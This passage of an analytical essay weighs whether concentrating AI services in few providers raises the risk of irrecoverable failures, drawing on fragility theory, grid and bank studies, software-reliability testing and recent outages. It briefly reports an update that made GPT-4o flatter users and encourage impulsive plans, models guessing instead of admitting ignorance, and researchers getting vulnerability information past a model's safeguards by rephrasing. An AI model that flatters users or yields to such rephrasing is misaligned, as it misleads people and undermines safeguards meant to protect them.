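These averages treat a disaster as a loss that a society can make up in later, better years, but some losses are irrecoverable. Suppose that this is so whenever at least half the capacity fails at once. With a single unit, every failure is then irrecoverable, and the chance of at least one over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With ten units and β = 0.3, almost the only way to lose half the capacity at once is through the shared cause, so the chance is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%.

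| Arrangement | Average harm per year | Chance of irrecoverable loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 100 | 39% |
| Ten independent units | 10 | About one in a million |
| Ten units, β = 0.3 | 37 | 14% |
| The same, failing three times as often | 111 | 36% |
| The same, failing five times as often | 185 | 53% |

When the small units fail three times as often, the ten units do more harm on average than the single unit but are slightly less likely to cause an irrecoverable loss. The two measures differ more if harm is proportional to size. With *a* = 1, one unit and ten units with β = 0.3 have the same average harm, but the chance of an irrecoverable loss is still 39% for the one unit and 14% for the ten.

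Banks face the same difficulty when they measure risk. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) examines measures that scale in proportion to size, so that doubling a position doubles its measured risk. If a small position is acceptable under such a measure, so is one a million times larger, even if the larger one could ruin the bank. Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall, which are prominent in rules on how much capital banks must hold, do not rule out such positions.

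Repetition makes the problem worse. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb calls a catastrophe an "absorbing barrier", a state that nobody leaves. Someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes and flies a home-made aircraft may find each risk tolerable, but together they make an early death very likely. A country could similarly approve separate AI systems for its hospitals, grid and banks, find each risk acceptable, and still face a high chance of an irrecoverable loss over 50 years.

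The threshold is the weak point in applying this to AI, because few outages, even very large ones, are irrecoverable. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes how easily a thing breaks from how easily people can restore it. An egg and an electric fuse both break easily, but someone can reset a fuse. An AI service that stops is usually more like the fuse, but nobody can restore what the failure destroyed in the meantime, such as a patient's life or the only copy of a set of records. A threshold of half the capacity is therefore only a stand-in for irrecoverable loss, and a two-day failure of a tenth of the capacity could do more lasting damage than a two-minute failure of all of it.

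### Fragility as accelerating harm

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, give the idea of accelerating harm a formal basis, with a porcelain coffee cup as their standard example. They define fragility by what happens to the worst outcomes when conditions become more variable. Let *x* be an outcome, with lower values worse, let Ω be the centre of its distribution *f*, and let *K* be a threshold well below the centre. The losses beyond the threshold, each weighted by its probability, add up to

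ξ = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* below *K*

Fragility is how fast an object's expected loss from extreme events rises as its average downward deviation from a reference level rises. The object is fragile if slightly rougher conditions greatly increase that loss.

Taleb and Douady prove that if harm accelerates as shocks grow large and is otherwise proportional to them, the object that suffers the shocks is more fragile than their source. Harm accelerates when a shock *n* times as large does more than *n* times the harm, as when a large stone does more damage than the same weight in pebbles. If a shock of size *s* does harm *c*·*s*ᵃ, a shock *n* times as large does *n*ᵃ times the harm, so harm accelerates exactly when *a* is above 1.

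The two theories fit together if society is treated as the fragile system and each unit's failure as a shock to it, with the size of the unit as the size of the shock. Without this step, Taleb and Douady's theorem would describe how a system responds to outside shocks, not how much harm its own failure does to others.

They also give a general reason to expect harm to grow faster than the size of the shock. If a one-millimetre drop did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, ordinary walking would kill a person within hours. Close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes occur each day and harm nobody. Anything that has lasted a long time must therefore be nearly immune to small shocks. This reasoning is persuasive for porcelain, which cannot heal, but weaker for people and societies, which repair themselves between shocks and could survive many small ones even if each did its full proportional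 share of damage. The reasoning also does not help determine whether a failure that affects a million people is on the harmless part of the curve or the steep part.

Ansar and colleagues make a stronger claim, that larger systems need a proportionally smaller blow to break them. They borrow an example from Taleb, in which killing a cat might take a stone twice its weight, but killing an elephant might take a boulder only half its weight. The boulder is still far heavier than the stone, so the elephant survives many accidents that would kill a cat. Their main evidence comes from 245 large dams and concerns whether big investments lose money, so it provides little evidence of how much a failure harms other people.

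### Grids and banks

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, made almost the same comparison as the splitting model, but for electricity grids. They compared simulations of one connected grid of 1,600 nodes (the points where power lines meet) with simulations of sixteen separate grids of 100 nodes each. Random faults disabled lines, power shifted to the remaining lines, and some of the lines that became overloaded also failed.

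The small grids had more blackouts because each had fewer power stations to draw on and fewer routes for delivering power. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both arrangements, but very large blackouts were much more common in the large grid than in the sixteen small ones. Carreras and colleagues then calculated the cost of each blackout as the power lost multiplied by the duration. They had no data on duration, so they assumed it was proportional to the power lost, which made cost grow with the square of the blackout's size. They therefore assumed *a* = 2 rather than finding it.

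On that assumption, a grid had a best size, which depended on reliability. The best size was 230 nodes when an overloaded line had a 7.5% chance of failing, and 1,895 nodes, larger than any grid they simulated, when the chance was 0.9%. This is good evidence that acceleration and reliability have opposing effects, but poor evidence about how they balance in anything other than a grid. It also qualifies Perrow's expectation that breaking up the electricity industry would barely reduce efficiency, although he favoured decentralised networks rather than isolated ones. Carreras and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which tightly connected regions have only weak links to each other.

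The splitting model assumes that a unit fails completely or not at all, whereas the simulated grids had blackouts of many sizes. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reports that some researchers find a smooth range of blackout sizes, while others find that a blackout either stays very small or spreads to a large part of the system. Kornbluth and colleagues produced both patterns by changing how much overload the lines tolerate and how they fail. If the all-or-nothing pattern applies, a history of small failures is little help in predicting a large one.

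*The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (Lorenc and Zhang, 2018) compared how much financial stress at American banks of different sizes reduced economic growth. Stress at banks in the top 0.15% by size reduced growth more than three times as much as stress at banks in the top 1%. Harm therefore grows with size, but it may grow only in proportion to size or more slowly, because the very largest banks may also be more than three times as large as the wider group.

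Two bank failures in 2008 show that the harm from a failure can be only loosely related to its size. Martin Gruenberg of the US deposit insurer, quoted by Crane Data, contrasted Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets, with IndyMac, which had $30 billion. Washington Mutual's failure cost the insurance fund nothing, while IndyMac's cost it over $12 billion. These figures leave out the wider damage. The costs differed because JPMorgan Chase was large enough, and willing, to take over Washington Mutual at once, so the harm depended on whether another firm could carry on the failed bank's work.

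Banks also illustrate why it is hard to measure how much more often small units fail than large ones. Baron (2026) finds that the five largest banks in a country rarely fail in a crisis, although they take more risks beforehand and perform worse afterwards. Governments are much more likely to rescue these banks than smaller ones. A low failure rate among large units may therefore reflect rescues as much as sound management.

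### Whether the harm from AI failures accelerates

Nobody seems to have measured *a* for AI. The nearest work, *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), applies Taleb and Douady's ideas to groups of AI agents. It studies stress in the meaning and reliability of the information the agents handle, but does not measure how the harm from an outage changes as more customers depend on the service. For now, the only way to estimate *a* is to reason from how AI services fail and what people do next.

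Losing substitutes would push *a* above 1. Suppose that AI providers serve 100 customers in total and that rivals have room for 10 more. If a provider with 10 customers stops, all of them can switch to a rival. If a provider with 20 stops, 10 customers are left without one, and if a provider with 40 stops, 30 are. Doubling the provider's size from 20 to 40 therefore triples the harm, but doubling it again to 80 leaves 70 without a provider, only 2.3 times as many. In percentage terms, harm grows fastest just after the spare places run out and then becomes nearly proportional to size, so a single value of *a* is a simplification.

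Overloaded backups would make the harm grow even faster with size. If the 40 stranded customers all turn to a rival with room for 10, they may crash its service, cutting off the rival's own customers too. Power lines fail in the same way when they take on the load of a broken line nearby.

Harm from wrong output can also accelerate because, as more providers use the same faulty model, a second attempt is more likely to fail in the same way. Suppose a loan applicant tries two lenders at random, and a fraction *q* of lenders use a model that wrongly refuses the applicant. The chance that both refuse for this reason is *q*², which is 1% if a tenth of lenders use the model and 25% if half do. Here *a* is 2, and with three attempts it would be 3. This is the clearest case for premise 2 because the acceleration follows from how people ordinarily protect themselves.

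Human skill is also a substitute, and it disappears more slowly. When one hospital's model fails, the hospital can borrow staff from a neighbour where people still read laboratory results by hand. If every hospital has relied on the model for ten years, there may be no staff left with that skill. The harm from a failure would then depend on how widely and for how long people had used the model, even if the model had not changed.

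How much time people have to find a substitute depends partly on whether they can keep a stock. *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, a study of the economic cost of natural disasters, separates goods that firms can store from essential supplies that they cannot, such as electricity and water. A shortage of these supplies can paralyse all economic activity. AI services include both kinds. A publisher can keep a week's worth of finished illustrations, but a hospital cannot store readings of blood samples it has not yet taken.

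A large provider also hears about its mistakes sooner, which would keep *a* low. Suppose a provider starts correcting a fault after a thousand complaints, and one error in ten leads to a complaint. About ten thousand errors then occur before it acts, whether it has a million users or a billion, so the harm up to that point does not grow with size. Errors that occur while the provider prepares the correction do grow with size, so this advantage depends on a quick repair. It also disappears if users cannot see that the output is wrong, as with a loan refusal that gives no reason.

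Many uses of AI are also separate from each other and easy to postpone. If a chatbot is down for an hour, the total harm to a million people who wanted help with a birthday message is about a million times the harm to one, and none of them suffers much. The record of ordinary software, at least up to 2008, also suggests that widespread use need not lead to catastrophe. Perrow (2008) wrote in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* that software failures had not yet been catastrophic for society, although faulty code was everywhere and Windows dominated the market. He saw more danger in faulty code combined with designs in which everything depends on everything else.

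So *a* probably differs between uses. For birthday messages it is close to 1. For lending it could well be 2 or more, and for hospitals it may jump once a failure exceeds what neighbouring hospitals can absorb. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for services people cannot postpone and for decisions where they need a second opinion, but it has no support as a general statement about AI.

Hospitals and banks could learn how harm grows with the size of a failure without knowing how likely the failure is. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) points out that people can often estimate changes in harm more reliably than harm itself. A hospital group could switch off its model as a drill in one ward, then in two, then in four, and count the delayed results each time. If the delays more than double at each step, harm is accelerating over that range. But nobody could safely run the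 drill in every hospital in a region at once, which is the scale at which the substitutes would run out.

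## Whether greater reliability can make up for greater scale

A large AI system might fail so rarely that its size hardly matters. Premise 3 of the argument for limits is that nobody can show that failures become rarer fast enough to offset the greater harm each one causes.

Replacing several small units with one large one achieves part of the necessary reduction in failures, because there are fewer units to fail. In the splitting model, with harm growing as the square of size, one unit in place of ten independent ones did 100 times as much harm per failure, so it had to fail a tenth as often as each small unit to keep total expected harm the same. A provider could be this reliable without being able to prove it.

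### What testing can prove

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is exp(−λ*t*). A tester who sees *t* clean hours can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting exp(−λ*t*) equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

λ ≈ 3/*t*

If a system runs for a thousand hours without failing, this shows only that its failure rate is probably below three per thousand hours. To show a rate below one per billion hours, it would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing.

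Critical systems on civil aircraft are required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. This is reasonable, because *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Testing several copies of a system at once shortens the test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait on average 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

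Finding and repairing faults does not avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress in reliability slows because the faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and achieves less. In tests of one military command system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. On that trend, a tenfold gain in reliability would take about 80 times as much testing. Other programs may improve faster, but Littlewood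 and Strigini had consistently seen diminishing returns in their work.

A company might point instead to its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n* should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A provider that has released 50 sound updates would therefore have about a 2% chance of its next one being faulty. This assumes that the updates resemble each other, but a new AI model may differ from the last one in ways that nobody has measured.

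Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli found that testing is feasible for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can simulate more than a million years of operation. An AI model that advises on a monthly decision might be testable this way, provided that the testers know the right answer to each of some 14 million test questions.

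Cheap computing has made long tests easier since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that once testers can simulate enough hours, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that others have read into their work, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

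AI agents pose a more basic difficulty because the formula 3/*t* requires an agreed definition of failure and a stable set of tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that agents have neither. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and it may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A run without failures on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate on another.

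### Why a billion conversations are not enough

AI providers can run far more than ten copies. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day gets more trials in an hour than any aircraft system gets in its lifetime. If an error occurs once in ten million conversations, it will occur about a hundred times a day, and the provider can find it if users notice and complain. Large providers therefore have much better evidence than small ones about errors that users notice and complain about.

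But those billion conversations all run on the same model, and perhaps in the same data centres, so they count as only one day's observation of one system when estimating how often an update breaks the whole service. The right unit for that estimate is the system-year, or one system running for one year. By the same formula, it takes 300 system-years without a system-wide failure to show that such failures happen less than once a century. Four years of one service running without such a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.75 a year.

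In the American telephone network, good records for individual switches did not rule out a failure of many together. Littlewood and Strigini report that the Bell system's switches, which ran complex software, had met their target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Concentration demands greater reliability but leaves fewer systems to provide evidence of it. In the splitting model, it takes ten times as many system-years to show that the single unit fails a tenth as often as each small one. Because there are also a tenth as many systems, gathering that evidence takes 100 times as long. Smaller systems lose this advantage for any cause of failure they share. For example, a hundred services in one data centre provide only one year of evidence per year about fires there.

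New versions shorten the record further. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long period without failures afterwards can show that it has not. A provider that replaces its model every few months never accumulates such a period. Its earlier record can still justify some confidence in its data centres and staff, but much less in the new model.

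### Whether more capable models are more reliable

Models might still be getting reliable enough, even if nobody can prove it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 24 months, from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from a standard test of general assistance and 26 from a standard test of airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail.

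Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in general assistance. The newest models broke fewer rules and estimated their own chances of success more accurately, but were still inconsistent when repeating a task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can attempt the same task in more ways.

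These results are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they first appear, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, they score its consistency on that task as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that has a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. One that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, although it fails just as often. The second agent is easier to use safely, since its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. But the condition for scale concerns the number of failures, and an agent could halve its failures without improving this score.

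In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) also separate the pattern of errors from their number. They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (different mistakes on different attempts). Larger models made fewer errors overall. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the errors on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though this latter trend was noisy. The share also rose the longer a model reasoned or acted. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study.

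For concentrated AI, random errors (variance) are in one way less dangerous than consistent ones (bias). A model that always drops a minus sign misreads every such result in every hospital that uses it, whereas one that drops it at random misreads only some of them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers also reduces variance without affecting bias. They point out that this is impractical once a model acts on the world, because the world can't be reset for another attempt.

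The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it may have given a wrong answer or admitted that it does not know. The guessing rate is the share of these failures in which it gave a wrong answer. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

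The guessing rate does not consistently rise or fall with capability. Carbon had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's general index at its release, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But a small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) guesses only 8% of the time by the firm's count, less than Carbon does at its high reasoning setting. A low guessing rate also does not mean few wrong answers. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 10% of the questions. A nearly useless model that knows 10% and guesses on 8% of the rest is wrong on about 7%.

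Developers can probably reduce how often models invent facts if they try. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), earlier tests rewarded correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which gave developers a reason to build models that always attempt an answer. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, attributes part of Argon's gain in overall score to fewer invented facts. Capability and reliability can therefore rise together, but a buyer cannot infer one from the other.

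Even a developer's own figures can change too much to establish how far a model has improved. Fortune reports that on the day OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the company's web page first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor. Within hours, the page gave 2% and 9.4% instead. The improvement was about threefold by the first pair of figures and almost fivefold by the second. Someone who needed a fourfold improvement to justify wider use would have found the first pair insufficient and the second sufficient.

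### The doomed climber

Some philosophers argue that making AI safer could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

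1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore people should not do safety work.

They define failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, since a clean scalpel does not grow more dangerous over time. Checking an AI model for dropped minus signs could increase the danger, because a hospital that sees fewer errors may give the model more of its work.

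The first assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year after that. Failure is possible every year, but the chance that it ever happens is just under 2%. Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect safety to outpace danger in this way optimists, and give reasons to doubt them. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, so the yearly risk may stop falling at some level. The researchers also compare safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas damage needs no aim. The slow gains in testing the command system are consistent with this view. If the risk stopped falling at 0.1% a year, failure would eventually be certain, but it would take about 1,000 years on average.

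The second assumption resembles premise 2 of the argument for limits, with power in place of size. People who reject it hope to soften the fall, as a net under the climber would, instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that rescue measures depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm takes more precision than causing it. They accept that ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral drug against a known threat, are worthwhile. One measure can also both prevent falls and soften them. With the handholds fixed to the rock in their own example, the climber climbs higher but may fall less hard.

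The third assumption may well be true, but it may still not support the conclusion, because it concerns only the first failure. Suppose failures can recur and AI becomes steadily more powerful, so that a failure in year *t* does *t* units of harm. If failures occur at a rate of 10% a year, the first comes after 10 years on average and does an average of 10 units of harm. If safety work halves the rate, those averages rise to 20 years and 20 units. But over any fixed period, the expected number of failures halves and the average harm per failure stays the same, so expected harm over the first 20 years falls from 20 units to 10.

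Cappelen and colleagues consider this kind of reply and illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack may be on a larger place, but it is still right to save it. They respond that the cases differ if the first disaster changes what follows, for example because the loss of the village leads the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI which seems safe will attract more money and so become dangerous sooner. Both effects are possible, but someone would have to show that they do more harm than safety work prevents.

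Another reply is that people might learn from a failure, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that institutions could apply the lessons fast enough. Others say that the benefits of AI justify the risk. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can calculate with any confidence whether they do.

The assumption that matters most to the question of limits is that the climber can always go higher, which Cappelen and colleagues do not emphasize. If she cannot climb above ten feet, chalk makes a fall less likely and never makes it worse than a fall from ten feet. A cap on AI's power or reach would similarly remove much of the danger in safety work. Their argument therefore supports combining limits with safety work more than it supports abandoning safety work, and they themselves mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among its possible consequences.

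A related argument is that controlling a sufficiently complex system is hopeless. Nobody can understand such a system as a whole, so engineers divide it into parts and miss the interactions that matter. If external control is not enough, the system's internal controls must work on the first attempt, permanently and in all conditions, but software always has bugs. Designs that would be harmless in a weak system become destructive in a powerful one. People who make this argument conclude that developers should ask which AI systems can be made safe before asking how to make them safe.

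The climber argument implies that safety work is harmful, but this one implies only that it will not be enough. This argument also assumes a very capable AI that gets around restrictions, which the argument for limits does not need to assume. Its requirement of perfection at the first attempt is reasonable where a single failure would be irrecoverable. Elsewhere that standard is too strict, as the record of air traffic control shows.

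### What aviation shows

Aviation is the best evidence against premise 3. Fatal accidents became much rarer per flight as air traffic grew, and aircraft software has performed far better than tests could have shown. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that testing can show a rate of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours for each system. With 100 critical systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40 from all causes, including pilot error.

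Bishop's explanation is that engineers repair faults after they appear. If they find and remove a fault with probability *p*(fix) each time it causes a failure, it causes 1/*p*(fix) failures on average before it is gone. If each failure leads to an accident with probability *p*(acc), then *N* faults cause at most

*N* × *p*(acc) / *p*(fix)

accidents on average over the whole life of the fleet. With one fault, a 10% chance of repair and one accident per 1,000 failures, the fleet can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents. The number of aircraft does not appear in the formula, so a fleet ten times as large has no more accidents in total, provided that it stays on the ground during repairs. If it keeps flying through a three-month repair, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021.

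This is a serious challenge to the idea that more use means more harm, and it applies well to AI errors that different users encounter at different times. A rare misreading of one kind of blood test might harm a few patients before someone reports it, and the fix then protects every hospital. Bishop admits that regulators do not currently accept such arguments and that the first users may bear more risk than later ones.

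The argument that greater reliability can make up for greater scale fails when one fault reaches everyone at once. Aviation grew mainly by adding flights, and one crash still kills at most several hundred people. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because of the same design flaw before regulators grounded the model worldwide. If a faulty AI update reaches every customer within an hour, the first failure can affect all of them. Shutting down the AI model then causes an outage, which may itself be the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues similarly say that they would worry more about vehicles that carried millions of people.

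Large providers can spread the cost of safety over more users. A $10 million test costs $10 per user for a company with a million users, and one cent per user for a company with a billion. This is a good reason to expect large providers to have fewer ordinary errors, unless competition leads them to spend the money elsewhere. But no provider can have 300 years of experience with a model released last month, whatever its budget. It can still make its failures more like aviation's by sending each update to a few customers first, so that a fault reaches one hospital before it reaches all of them.

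## What outages, faulty updates and sudden withdrawals have shown

### Two faulty updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Windows customers and crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. AI was not involved, but the outage clearly shows what can happen when one supplier updates all its customers at once. CrowdStrike's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that made the program look for a twenty-first input when other code supplied only twenty. The program then read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the twenty-first field.

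CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many that had crashed could not run long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows installations to be running again.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of them. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other US airlines with the same problem recovered sooner. The harm therefore depended on how many computers failed, what they were used for and how well each customer coped without them. CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the harm by sending the file to a few customers first, as it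 now does.

OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 was harder to notice. It made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's tests and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

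OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and the next day began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about four days, although the service never stopped. A trial with a few users did not reveal the problem, because people seldom complain about being flattered. OpenAI might have caught it by testing for flattery or giving more weight to the testers' doubts. Restoring the old version ended the flattery for everyone but could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

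### The morning three AI services failed

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43 a.m. Claude recovered by 12:16 p.m. and Grok by 1:07 p.m.

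Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three failures overlapped for 93 minutes, measured from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. This probably overstates how long most people had no alternative. OpenAI fixed its main fault after 34 minutes, although more errors followed. User reports of trouble with ChatGPT fell from over 37,000 at about 11 a.m. to under 1,500 by noon, according to The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. Those reports show when the trouble peaked, but not how many people it affected.

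Claude and Grok are rival models, but they can depend on the same computing supplier and may have failed for the same reason. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but did not disclose what had gone wrong. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one such partner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use the entire capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips SpaceXAI owns. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for this site and a second one, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026).

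The timing also points to a shared cause. If Claude had one incident a day, at a random time, the chance that it would start within five minutes of Grok's would be 10 in 1,440, or about 0.7%. Incidents probably cluster in working hours, so the true chance of a coincidence is somewhat higher. Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem. It also rents computing from other companies, which may be why Claude had high error rates but did not stop completely.

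OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's failure to a routing error. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two, which fits this idea, but Microsoft's Azure cloud also had trouble that morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that no common cause had been publicly confirmed.

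Whatever the cause, customers who planned to switch to another provider found that the other provider might be down too. Duke University offers its members both OpenAI's services and Claude, and its IT office's log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), records trouble with both. Ticong recommends that companies test their plans by removing the main model from a piece of work and checking whether staff can finish with the backup. This test would reveal missing passwords and incompatible software, but a company also needs to ask where its backup runs, because the test would not reveal that both models ran in the same building.

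### The order that switched off two models

Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because of a US government order rather than a technical failure. The order required the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time.

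Officials worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find them too. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg that companies used the same models to find flaws in their own code, so the withdrawal hurt defenders as well as attackers.

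Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for only three days, so the figure indicates its reach better than how much people depended on it. In a post quoted by CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns said that researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. These users lost something they were trying out. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so users could fall back on them.

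Recovery took almost three weeks, although a cloud analyst had told Roytburg to expect a settlement within 48 hours. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government let selected public bodies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards. Ordinary users regained Fable 5 on 1 July, and customers of the big cloud companies soon afterwards. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the same could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

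Everything that one legal order can switch off can therefore fail together. The same order would have done far more harm if Fable 5 had been in hospitals for three years and Anthropic had retired its predecessors. A notice period would have helped customers prepare, and a reliable nationality check would have let Anthropic keep the models running for Americans. Customers could also have reduced the harm themselves. The consultancy Gartner advised them to choose a substitute for each task, and to pause any work that could not tolerate one, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to a weaker model. The US Department of War, which had clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere and said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

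### A flaw behind most of the web

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

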